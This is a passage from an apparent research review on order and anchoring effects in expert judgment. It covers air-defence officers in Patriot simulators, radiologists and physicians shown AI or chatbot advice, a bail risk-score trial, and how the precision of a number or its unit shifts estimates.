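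The weights produce what Hogarth and Einhorn call a contrast effect. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, explain that a strong belief loses more from negative information than a weak one does, and gains less from positive information. The simplest weights with this property are *w*ₖ = 1 − *S*ₖ₋₁ for evidence in favour and *w*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ for evidence against. (The full model also multiplies each weight by a number for the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence, which is 1 here.)

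Suppose the officer is undecided, at 0.5, and receives one item that suggests an attacker (+0.6) and one that suggests a friend (−0.6). If the hostile item comes first, her belief that the aircraft is hostile goes to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, then 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32.

If the friendly item comes first, it goes to

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20, then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68.

An officer who sees evidence that an aircraft is hostile and then evidence that it is friendly ends up thinking it is probably friendly. If she sees the same two items in the opposite order, she ends up thinking it is probably hostile. This is a recency effect, in which the later item has more influence. Someone who used probability theory, and thought the two items independent and equally strong, would return to a probability of 0.5 in either order.

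With these weights, two conflicting items leave a gap between the two final beliefs equal to the product of the items' strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the officer believed at the start. Two conflicting items of strength 0.2 would leave a gap of only 0.04. If both items point the same way, there is no gap. For example, hostile items of +0.6 and +0.2 take her from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order.

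*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support the model on this point. A recency effect appeared when the evidence was inconsistent, and it was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength. It persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

### What happens to the first label

An initial label such as "assumed enemy" can enter the model as a high starting belief. Suppose the label starts one officer at 0.9, another starts at 0.5, and both receive the hostile item and then the friendly one. They end at about 0.38 and 0.32, so two strong items remove most of the label's influence. Under probability theory, the two items would cancel and the officers would stay at 0.9 and 0.5. If the label was a sound starting point, the officers in the model have given it too little weight.

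The model also predicts that the same disconfirming item has more impact when the anchor, here the officer's current belief that an aircraft is hostile, is larger. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues single out this prediction in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. In the model, a friendly item rated −0.6 would take an undecided officer from 50 to 20 percent and an officer who is 95 percent sure down to 38 percent. Under probability theory, an item strong enough to take someone from 50 to 20 percent should take someone at 95 percent only to about 83 percent.

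This is nearly the opposite of diagnostic anchoring. Both can't be the usual response to the same evidence, so the conditions under which each occurs matter.

### When the model predicts primacy

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that the order effect depends on the task. With short, simple items, people who judge after each item should show recency, but people who judge only at the end should show primacy. Primacy is expected because people who judge once may form an impression from the first item and then make a single adjustment for all the others together.

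Suppose an officer receives two hostile items of +0.6 and two friendly items of −0.6. If she judges after each item, she applies the formula four times. If she judges once, suppose that she starts from the belief the first item gives her, then adjusts for the average of the other three. Her final belief that the aircraft is hostile will be:

| Order of evidence | Judges after every item | Judges once, at the end |
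|---|---|---|
| Two hostile, then two friendly | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Two friendly, then two hostile | 0.85 | 0.36 |

The first item has so much influence in the last column because the other three together count as a single item. An officer could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same four reports, depending on how often someone asks for her opinion.

If the items are complex, people may have to process them one at a time even if they answer only at the end, so the model again predicts recency. Something like this seems to have happened in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996). Family doctors read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan, then estimated the probability of a transient ischemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain. Their estimates were lower when the history of cancer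 came at the end of the case than at the beginning, even when they made only one estimate.

In a long series, people tire or pay less attention, so later items change their judgments less and the model predicts a shift toward primacy. This may partly explain why the Army intelligence analysts kept their first choice of enemy route over the course of 45 reports.

An air-defence engagement doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. An operator decides once whether to fire, but she watches the track continuously and may have to report on it several times before that. Her evidence also mixes simple items, such as a transponder code, with complex ones, such as a flight path.

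### Patriot officers in the simulator

Adelman and Bresnick (1992), in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*, gave officers in the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, the same information in different sequences. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed both how the officers identified aircraft and whether they engaged them. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) is a shorter paper, apparently on the same experiment.

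The effect on engagements matters because a changed judgment doesn't always change what people do, as the Iowa doctors' treatment choices showed. The order of evidence can change whether an officer fires only if it moves her belief across the level at which she would fire. In the two-item example, final beliefs of 0.32 and 0.68 would lead to different actions if she fired at anything above 0.5, but not if she waited until her belief reached 0.9.

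This could partly explain why the effect appeared only under some conditions. Rules of engagement often dictate the action once a track is identified, so an officer who calls a track hostile may have little further choice. An order effect on the identification would then also affect the decision.

Adelman and Bresnick describe the officers' judgments as biased and say the results agree with theoretical predictions about how operators process information. They proposed testing next whether a different display could remove the bias. The experiment supports their conclusion that designers of military computer systems need to understand how operators reason. But officers in a simulator know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and we can't tell from the experiment how often the order of evidence would change a real engagement.

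*Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment* (Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick, 1993), a paper-and-pencil study with air-defence personnel, also found that later items of evidence had more influence when people judged them one at a time, as the model predicts. But the simulator shows an officer a track's history, which a written list doesn't, and she can use that history to reinterpret later evidence.

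### Explaining evidence away

In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk on the research at Fort Bliss, Adelman argues that officers show a primacy effect when they can explain the latest information away and a recency effect when they can't. He says the context of the task can lead experienced officers to interpret the same information differently when it comes in a different order.

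In a hypothetical case, a track flies along a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, then leaves it and turns toward the battery. An officer who already thinks the track is friendly might suppose that the aircraft is damaged or the pilot is lost. Another track approaches from outside the corridor and then joins it. An officer who already thinks this one is hostile might suppose that the pilot is using the corridor as cover. Both explanations let the officers keep their first view.

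The simple model leaves this out because it gives an item the same rating wherever it comes in the sequence. Suppose instead that the officer discounts the second item because she can partly explain it away. In the two-item example, reducing its strength from 0.6 to 0.1 gives a final belief of

0.80 − 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.72

when the hostile item comes first, and 0.28 when the friendly item comes first. The first item now wins. If she reduces the second item's strength only to 0.375, she ends at 0.5 in both orders, because her discounting exactly cancels the contrast effect.

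An officer whose final answer doesn't depend on the order of the evidence may still be making two errors that happen to cancel. A remedy for one error could make the other worse. Training officers to hold on to their first identification would help if they overreact to the latest report, but would do harm if they already explain such reports away.

Adelman's idea partly fits the USS Vincennes case, since the crew could explain the airliner's silence by assuming it was an attacker. But the false reports that the plane was descending came last and agreed with the earlier F-14 label, so both primacy and recency would have pushed the captain toward firing.

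A weakness of the idea is that people can usually invent an explanation for a contrary report after the fact. If researchers infer that an officer could explain an item away just from the fact that she showed primacy, no result could contradict the idea. To test it, they would need to ask other officers in advance how easily they could explain away each item, then use their answers to predict which sequences will produce primacy and which will produce recency.

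### Two people at the console

Adelman reports that the order effect appeared in two-person teams as well as in individuals. Partners who watch the same screen receive the evidence in the same order, so they may make the same mistake, much like analysts who have read the same first assessment. One partner may also hear the other's interpretation before forming her own.

If so, adding people to a crew would help less than giving one of them a different starting point. A second officer could, for instance, come to a track late, without seeing its label, and read all the evidence at once. She might still give too much weight to the top of the list, so an experiment would have to vary its order too. The tests at Fort Bliss don't show whether such an officer would do better, or whether a crew could spare one.

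### Is it a mistake?

The order of events can be legitimate evidence. An aircraft that leaves a safe corridor as it nears a battery has done something different from one that enters the corridor at the same point, although both have been inside and outside it. Officers who judge the two differently may be recognizing a pattern they learned in training.

In *Information Order and Outcome Framing*, Perrin, Barnett and colleagues (2001) examined this defence of experienced decision-makers with US Navy personnel. They found an order effect in a realistic anti-air task and still regarded it as a bias that training or decision support might reduce. Their result extends the finding from Patriot operators to naval officers, whose work is closer to that of the Vincennes's crew.

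The cleanest way to separate bias from pattern recognition is to keep the order of events the same and change only the order in which officers learn of them. For example, two groups could both see a track turn at 10:03, but one group could hear about a 10:01 transponder reply immediately and the other only at 10:05. If each report included the time of the event, both groups would end up knowing what the aircraft did and when, so any difference in their judgments would be hard to justify.

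Order effects have also appeared among experienced professionals outside air defence. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* found a recency effect in both more and less experienced doctors. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that the order of evidence changed experienced tax professionals' opinions on ambiguous questions, while the client's preferred answer did not. Inexperienced professionals were swayed by the client's preference but not by the order. A case history or a tax file, unlike a moving track, usually contains the same information in any order, so the effect in these studies is harder to justify as pattern recognition.

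The officers in these experiments were trained for the task, but the order of the evidence still changed their judgments and, at Fort Bliss, their decisions to engage. The first item did not always have the most influence. A wrong first label is most dangerous when it makes later evidence easy to explain away. When a later report is hard to reconcile with the label, officers may give the report too much weight and, if it is false, abandon a correct label.

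## Professionals shown a machine's score: radiologists and bail judges

Radiologists and bail judges now often see a computer's assessment of a case before they finish their own. The assessment is an informative anchor, so they should usually move some way toward it, but it is hard to know how far. Researchers can study its effect by withholding it from some professionals, or deliberately making it wrong, and seeing how their judgments change. Nobody could do the same with the F-14 label in the Vincennes engagement.

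### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, though the researchers had chosen its suggestions. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean probable cancer. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

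| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped readers when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the field, correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Dratsch called this surprising in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

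Nobody read the same mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 the readers would have got wrong anyway. Some of their trust was also reasonable. If a reader knew nothing about the system and saw that its first ten suggestions were right, a standard rule of probability would put the chance that the next one was right at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent. The true chance was 70 percent. But she also had the mammogram in front of her, and the wrong suggestions contradicted it.

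*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unassisted readings. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

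With three readers in each group, this is only weak evidence that experts can resist a false alarm. The false alarm may have been easier to resist than a wrong BI-RADS category, because a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check.

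### Before or after a first reading

Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident the system is. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) did this in an experiment that also varied when the AI's output appeared. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output along with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

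| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported findings that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on findings they saw but the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
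| Called the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately followed it more, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The differences are small, and with 19 participants, several could be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here. Only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 percent.

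Comparing findings just below and just above the 60 percent threshold better shows how much the flags mattered. A finding at 59 percent has nearly the same evidence as one at 61 percent, but only the second gets a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the findings and estimated a jump at the threshold of 24 percentage points for these radiologists, against 11 for those who diagnosed first.

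The 24 points probably overstate the flag's effect. The radiologists who diagnosed first almost never revised, so most of their 11-point jump must have existed before they saw any flag, perhaps because findings above the threshold were easier to see. If so, the flag caused roughly 15 of the other group's 24 points.

Seeing the AI's flag before diagnosing made the most difference for less important findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed no immediate care, radiologists reported it 76 percent of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65 percent if they diagnosed first. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical diagnoses.

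The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. This was probably too few. Each diagnosis was a yes or a no, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The AI was right on 94 percent of findings and these radiologists on 90 percent, and they disagreed on 11 percent. If the AI alone was right on *a* percent of findings and the radiologist alone on *b* percent, then

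*a* + *b* = 11 and *a* − *b* = 4, so *a* = 7.5 and *b* = 3.5.

The AI was therefore right in about two thirds of the disagreements, if "right" means agreeing with 10 to 13 other radiologists, at least half of whom had to report a finding for the researchers to count it as present. Making a provisional diagnosis protected these radiologists from the AI's mistakes mainly by leading them to ignore the AI. They may have anchored on their own first answer or disliked reopening a finished task, which is the explanation Fogliato and colleagues prefer.

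An auditor forms an expectation first to test the client's figure, whereas a radiologist wants the best diagnosis. A radiologist who won't revise her first reading loses whatever the AI could add.

When people do revise, they don't always look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and could change their answers. Some changed a category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

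### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with an AI's probabilities for each disease, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing its probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

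The radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's, so they had not ignored it. The AI improved their diagnoses when it was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. Extra evidence would not, on average, make someone who combined it correctly less accurate, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

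Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which the paper calls automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

An example shows how the two errors interact. Suppose that a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks, that the X-ray leads a radiologist to put it at 80 percent, and that the AI gives 80 percent too. In odds, each is 4 to 1. If the two assessments were independent, she should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If both came from the same shadow on the film, the AI would add nothing and she should stay at 80. Now suppose she treats the AI as independent but gives it only half weight, which means taking the square root of its odds:

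4 × √4 = 8 to 1, or about 89 percent.

The radiologist has given the AI less weight than independent evidence deserves and has still moved too far toward its score. Agarwal and colleagues show that AI would always help a radiologist whose only error was giving it too little weight. Seeing the score can make her worse off only if she moves too far toward it.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper that reports an experiment on how people learn from AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

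A single habit could produce both this error and the seemingly opposite one in the mammogram experiment. Suppose a radiologist always moves halfway from her own estimate to the AI's, when the AI deserves 80 percent of the weight. On average she uses it too little, but in the few cases where it is badly wrong, she still moves halfway to a bad answer. Researchers will therefore report over-reliance if they look only at wrong suggestions, and neglect if they look at all cases.

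Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, made a similar argument in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, and told RSNA (2025) that radiology was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### What happens over two years of use

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84 percent of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97 percent of the time when it found none. They rejected 30 percent of its positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, and others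 accepted nearly all of them.

The fall from 30 to 12 percent could mean that radiologists learned that the AI was usually right. It could also mean that they stopped checking, since each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans per month. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is a crude measure of whether radiologists missed more embolisms. To distinguish the explanations, specialists would have to reread a random sample of the flagged scans from both years without seeing the AI's output.

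Professionals can learn how much weight to give a machine's findings only if they find out which ones were wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), players of a naval game had two AI advisers and often blamed the wrong one when they saw the result only after a series of decisions.

### Physicians and a chatbot's deliberate errors

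Chatbots built on large language models give physicians a diagnosis with reasons instead of a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate such a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

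Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger still.

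But the trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice, which led some physicians away from correct diagnoses they would have made alone, with the benefit of correct advice, which helped some in the other group make diagnoses they would have missed. At least some of the gap probably comes from the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

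Physicians can also make too little use of a chatbot. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had one with physicians who did not. According to a review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it would have done better to follow it more. But written cases suit a language model, because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

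*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, tested a way of helping physicians tell good recommendations from bad ones. Seventy-two trained physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

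This is encouraging, but the trial can't show whether the traffic light made physicians examine the case more carefully or whether they deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. A useful follow-up would test cases where the light is green and the recommendation is wrong.

### A risk score in the bail court

Bail judges, like radiologists, have to make a prediction, in their case about what a person will do if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin, and analyse it in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), calls the trial the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

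The software uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The researchers computed the recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only in cases chosen at random. These figures come from their counts:

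| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the software recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the software recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the software's recommendation in 75 percent of cases when the judge saw it and in 70 percent when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Someone who had only the court's records and saw the 75 percent figure might wrongly conclude that the software was largely deciding bail. The recommendation also seems to have changed who had to pay bail without changing how many people did.

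Comparing the judge's mistakes is harder. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment helps because both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond to 2 more such people in every 100 when shown the score, the judge must be demanding cash bail from 2 fewer, even though the researchers can't identify these people. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate the difference in error rates between the two groups, which was not significant.

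They also estimated that the software alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crimes, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. The judge was therefore right not to follow it closely, whereas the chest radiologists were wrong to give their AI so little weight. The bail results are interim, though, and cover one county and one tool.

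Most other research on judges who depart from risk scores relies on court records. Some of it uses the fact that courts often assign cases more or less at random to strict and lenient judges. If a lenient judge releases 80 percent of defendants and a strict one 70 percent, researchers can use the difference in later crimes to estimate how risky the extra 10 percent were. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the work closest to theirs is by Angelova and colleagues, who compare judges with an algorithm by studying cases where judges override it.

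Such comparisons can show whether overriding the score was a mistake, but they provide little evidence about anchoring. A judge who overrides a score of 6 may still have set a higher bail than she would have without seeing it. When she agrees with the score, she may have reached the same decision on her own, as the Dane County judge usually did.

### Separating anchoring from reasonable use

Suppose a radiologist sees an AI score of 70 percent for pneumonia and reports 60 percent. She might have anchored on the score, given sensible weight to a good score, or reached 60 percent on her own. Three additions to an experiment help distinguish these explanations.

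- A control group sees no score. If its average is 59, the score made little difference.
- Randomly altered scores show how strongly the number pulls. If some radiologists see 70 for an X-ray and others see 50, and they answer 60 and 54 on average, the anchoring index is 6/20, or 0.3.
- An estimate recorded before the score appears shows how far each person moved, which group averages can hide.

Researchers have to compare this index with the weight that the real score deserves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that weight from cases that radiologists had read without AI, by relating the specialists' diagnoses to both the radiologists' own probabilities and the AI's predictions. The radiologists in the example moved too far if the best weight is 0.1, and not far enough if it is 0.6.

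Counting how often people give the machine's wrong answer is less informative. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted automation bias when a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure leaves out a resident who moves from category 2 to 3 because the AI wrongly suggested 5, and includes one who would have chosen 5 without the AI.

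Recording an estimate first can change what people do next, as it seems to have done with the veterinary radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also had radiologists read the same patients with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, so they would have time to forget their first answer.

Because researchers can't ethically give a judge a false score for a real defendant, they can use the software's thresholds instead, as in the comparison of findings just below and just above 60 percent. Two defendants with almost the same record may fall on opposite sides of the line between a signature bond and cash bail. If the judge treats them very differently, the recommendation is probably the reason. The comparison is valid only for defendants near the line. The recommendation may matter much less for defendants with extreme scores, because the judge would have reached the same decision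 without it.

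## How precision, rounding and scale change an anchor's pull

The designers of an AI system can show a radiologist the same finding as 61.4 percent, 61 percent or a red triangle. Most research on whether such choices change an anchor's effect has studied prices, such as $5,000 versus $4,988. In five studies, the marketing professors Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy found that people adjusted less from a precise number than from a round one (*Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, 2008).

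In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pricing and the brain*, people imagined buying a plasma television and guessed what the shop had paid for it. Some saw a retail price of $5,000, and others saw $4,988 or $5,012. Those who saw $5,000 guessed much lower, and their guesses were more often round numbers. Because the other two prices were on either side of $5,000, a slightly higher or lower retail price can't explain the difference.

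### Finer steps

Janiszewski and Uy think that people adjust from an anchor in steps, and that the steps are smaller when the anchor is more precise. Someone who starts at $5,000 might think in hundreds of dollars, and someone who starts at $4,988 might think in tens. If each takes four steps down, they end at $4,600 and $4,948.

This example assumes that both people take the same number of steps. If they instead continue until they reach a plausible price, the step size affects only how far they overshoot it. Suppose a buyer finds any wholesale price below $4,250 plausible. In steps of $500 from $5,000 she stops at $4,000, and in steps of $50 from $4,988 she stops at $4,238. The gap between the two can't exceed one large step. Both versions also assume that people adjust in steps in one direction, and the time-pressure experiments by Röseler and colleagues are evidence against that.

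Janiszewski and Uy also looked at five years of house sales in Alachua County, Florida. Sellers who listed a house at a precise price, such as $499,500 instead of $500,000, sold for closer to their asking price. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a seller who names a precise price may have had the house valued and have better reasons to hold firm.

Chandler (2023) repeated part of this work and found the precision effect again, though not an interaction that the original had reported. The replication is recorded in *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, a page in FORRT's atlas of replication studies. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, tested several features of anchors and lists precision among those with small or null effects.

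The published record probably exaggerates the effect of precision. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, counted 49 published studies on the question, and all of them had found that more precise numbers were stronger anchors. If the effect is real and each study independently had an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the chance that all 49 would succeed is

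0.8⁴⁹ ≈ 0.00002.

Even if each study had a 95 percent chance of finding an effect, all 49 would find one only about 8 percent of the time. So some researchers probably found no effect and didn't publish, and the true effect is probably smaller than the published estimates.

### Precision as a sign of knowledge

People may also stay close to a precise number because they think that whoever gave it knows more. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer argued in 2014 that speakers usually don't give more detail than they have evidence for, so listeners can treat detail as a sign of confidence. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz that fits this argument. People expected a battery to last 89 minutes if its maker promised "up to 2 hours", and 106 minutes if it promised "up to 120 minutes".

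Mason, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Precise offers are potent anchors*, tested this explanation in negotiations. In one experiment, 280 people imagined that a shopkeeper in Istanbul wanted $20, $19 or $21 for some bangles. Their counteroffers differed from the round price by $9.54 on average and from the precise ones by $8.17. In another, people selling a textbook adjusted by $10.56 after an offer of $20, but by $7.79 after $19.85 or $20.15. The textbook result can't be explained only by other researchers' proposal that precise prices feel smaller, because sellers should then have adjusted more after a precise offer.

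Another 238 people received an offer of $2,000, $1,865 or $2,135 for a used car. They thought a buyer who made a precise offer had done more research, and this belief explained part of the effect. The belief is reasonable because people seldom make precise offers. None of the 356 opening offers that executives and business students made in class exercises was exact to the dollar.

Precision may matter less in a real negotiation. Mason and colleagues had 130 pairs negotiate face to face over a car, and told some buyers to open with a precise figure. Sellers adjusted by $3,197 after these offers and by $4,235 after round ones. But buyers who made precise offers had opened about $600 higher, so sellers had less reason to move. Final prices averaged $12,932 after precise offers and $13,022 after round ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

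### When precision backfires

Loschelder and colleagues asked whether more digits always help, and compared professionals with amateurs. In their first experiment, 223 German estate agents and 230 people outside the trade read about a house and gave the highest price they would pay. The asking price had between two and eight digits that weren't trailing zeros. For amateurs, the price they would pay rose steadily with the number of digits. For the agents, the best-fitting curve, in thousands of euros, was

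price = 481 + 101.3*d* − 10.55*d*²,

where *d* is the number of digits. This curve peaks at 101.3/(2 × 10.55), or about 4.8 digits. The two fitted lines give these prices:

| Digits | Example of asking price | Amateurs would pay | Agents would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €980,000 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| 5 | €978,790 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| 8 | €978,781.63 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

A second experiment, with jewellers and a diamond necklace, also produced a peak at about five digits. The difference in shape between the professionals' and amateurs' curves was only marginally reliable in each of these experiments, but it was clear when the researchers pooled all five experiments.

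The proposed explanation is that professionals know how people normally open a negotiation. An agent may take €978,790 as a sign of preparation and €978,781.63 as a sign that the seller doesn't know the business. This fits the finding that ratings of the seller's competence statistically accounted for the effect of precision. The ratings are weak evidence by themselves because one of the questions was whether the price was fair, and someone influenced by the anchor would probably say it was.

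A better test gave some professionals a reason for the very precise price. Car salespeople would pay €23,931 for a used Peugeot after a moderately precise asking price and €20,929 after one that included cents. When the seller explained that he had reached the price with cents by correcting an expert's valuation for a scratch and other factors, they would pay €23,350. The explanation may have worked by giving information about the car rather than by making the seller look competent. An experiment with recruiters partly answers this objection. When a job candidate explained his salary request, recruiters would pay more mainly if the request was very precise, although the evidence for this was again only marginal.

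In the car experiment, precision didn't backfire with mechanics, who know cars but rarely negotiate their sale. So the professionals were probably reacting to an unusual opening offer, which they could recognize without knowing more about the object's value. Loschelder and colleagues suggest that backfiring probably depends on having a human counterpart to judge and on a market where round numbers are usual. It might not occur in share trading, where highly precise prices are normal.

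### Months and years

The unit of an answer can affect a judgment even when nobody suggests a number. Rachlinski and colleagues gave American judges at a conference in 2010 a one-page case about a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar and pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. They asked some judges for a sentence in years and others for one in months.

| | Sentenced in years | Sentenced in months |
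|---|---|---|
| Judges | 71 | 60 |
| Average sentence | 9.7 years | 5.5 years |
| Median sentence | 9 years | 5 years |

Only 13 of the 60 judges who sentenced in months gave more than nine years, or 108 months. A judge who thought about the case in months may have found 108 a very large number, even though any judge could convert it to years.

Rachlinski and colleagues doubt that judges took the unit as a hint about how serious the crime was, although some American jurisdictions use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones. They argue that every judge knows manslaughter is serious, and that the shift affected sentences across the whole range. They also doubt that courts which sentence in months are more lenient, since judges probably get used to their own unit. They think the effect could reverse for very short sentences, where 24 months may seem longer than two years. Finland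 told its courts in 1991 to give short sentences in days instead of months, and sentences became shorter, but other reforms took effect at the same time.

The result fits the idea that judges have a stable sense of how bad a crime is but no stable way to turn that into a number. This is close to the scale distortion account of anchoring. In one of Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's tests of that account, described by Rachlinski and colleagues, people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds. But estimating the raccoon's weight didn't affect their estimates of the giraffe's height, or of how many grand pianos would balance it. Bahník's experiment counts against scale distortion as the main cause of anchoring, but doesn't explain away the judges' sentences.

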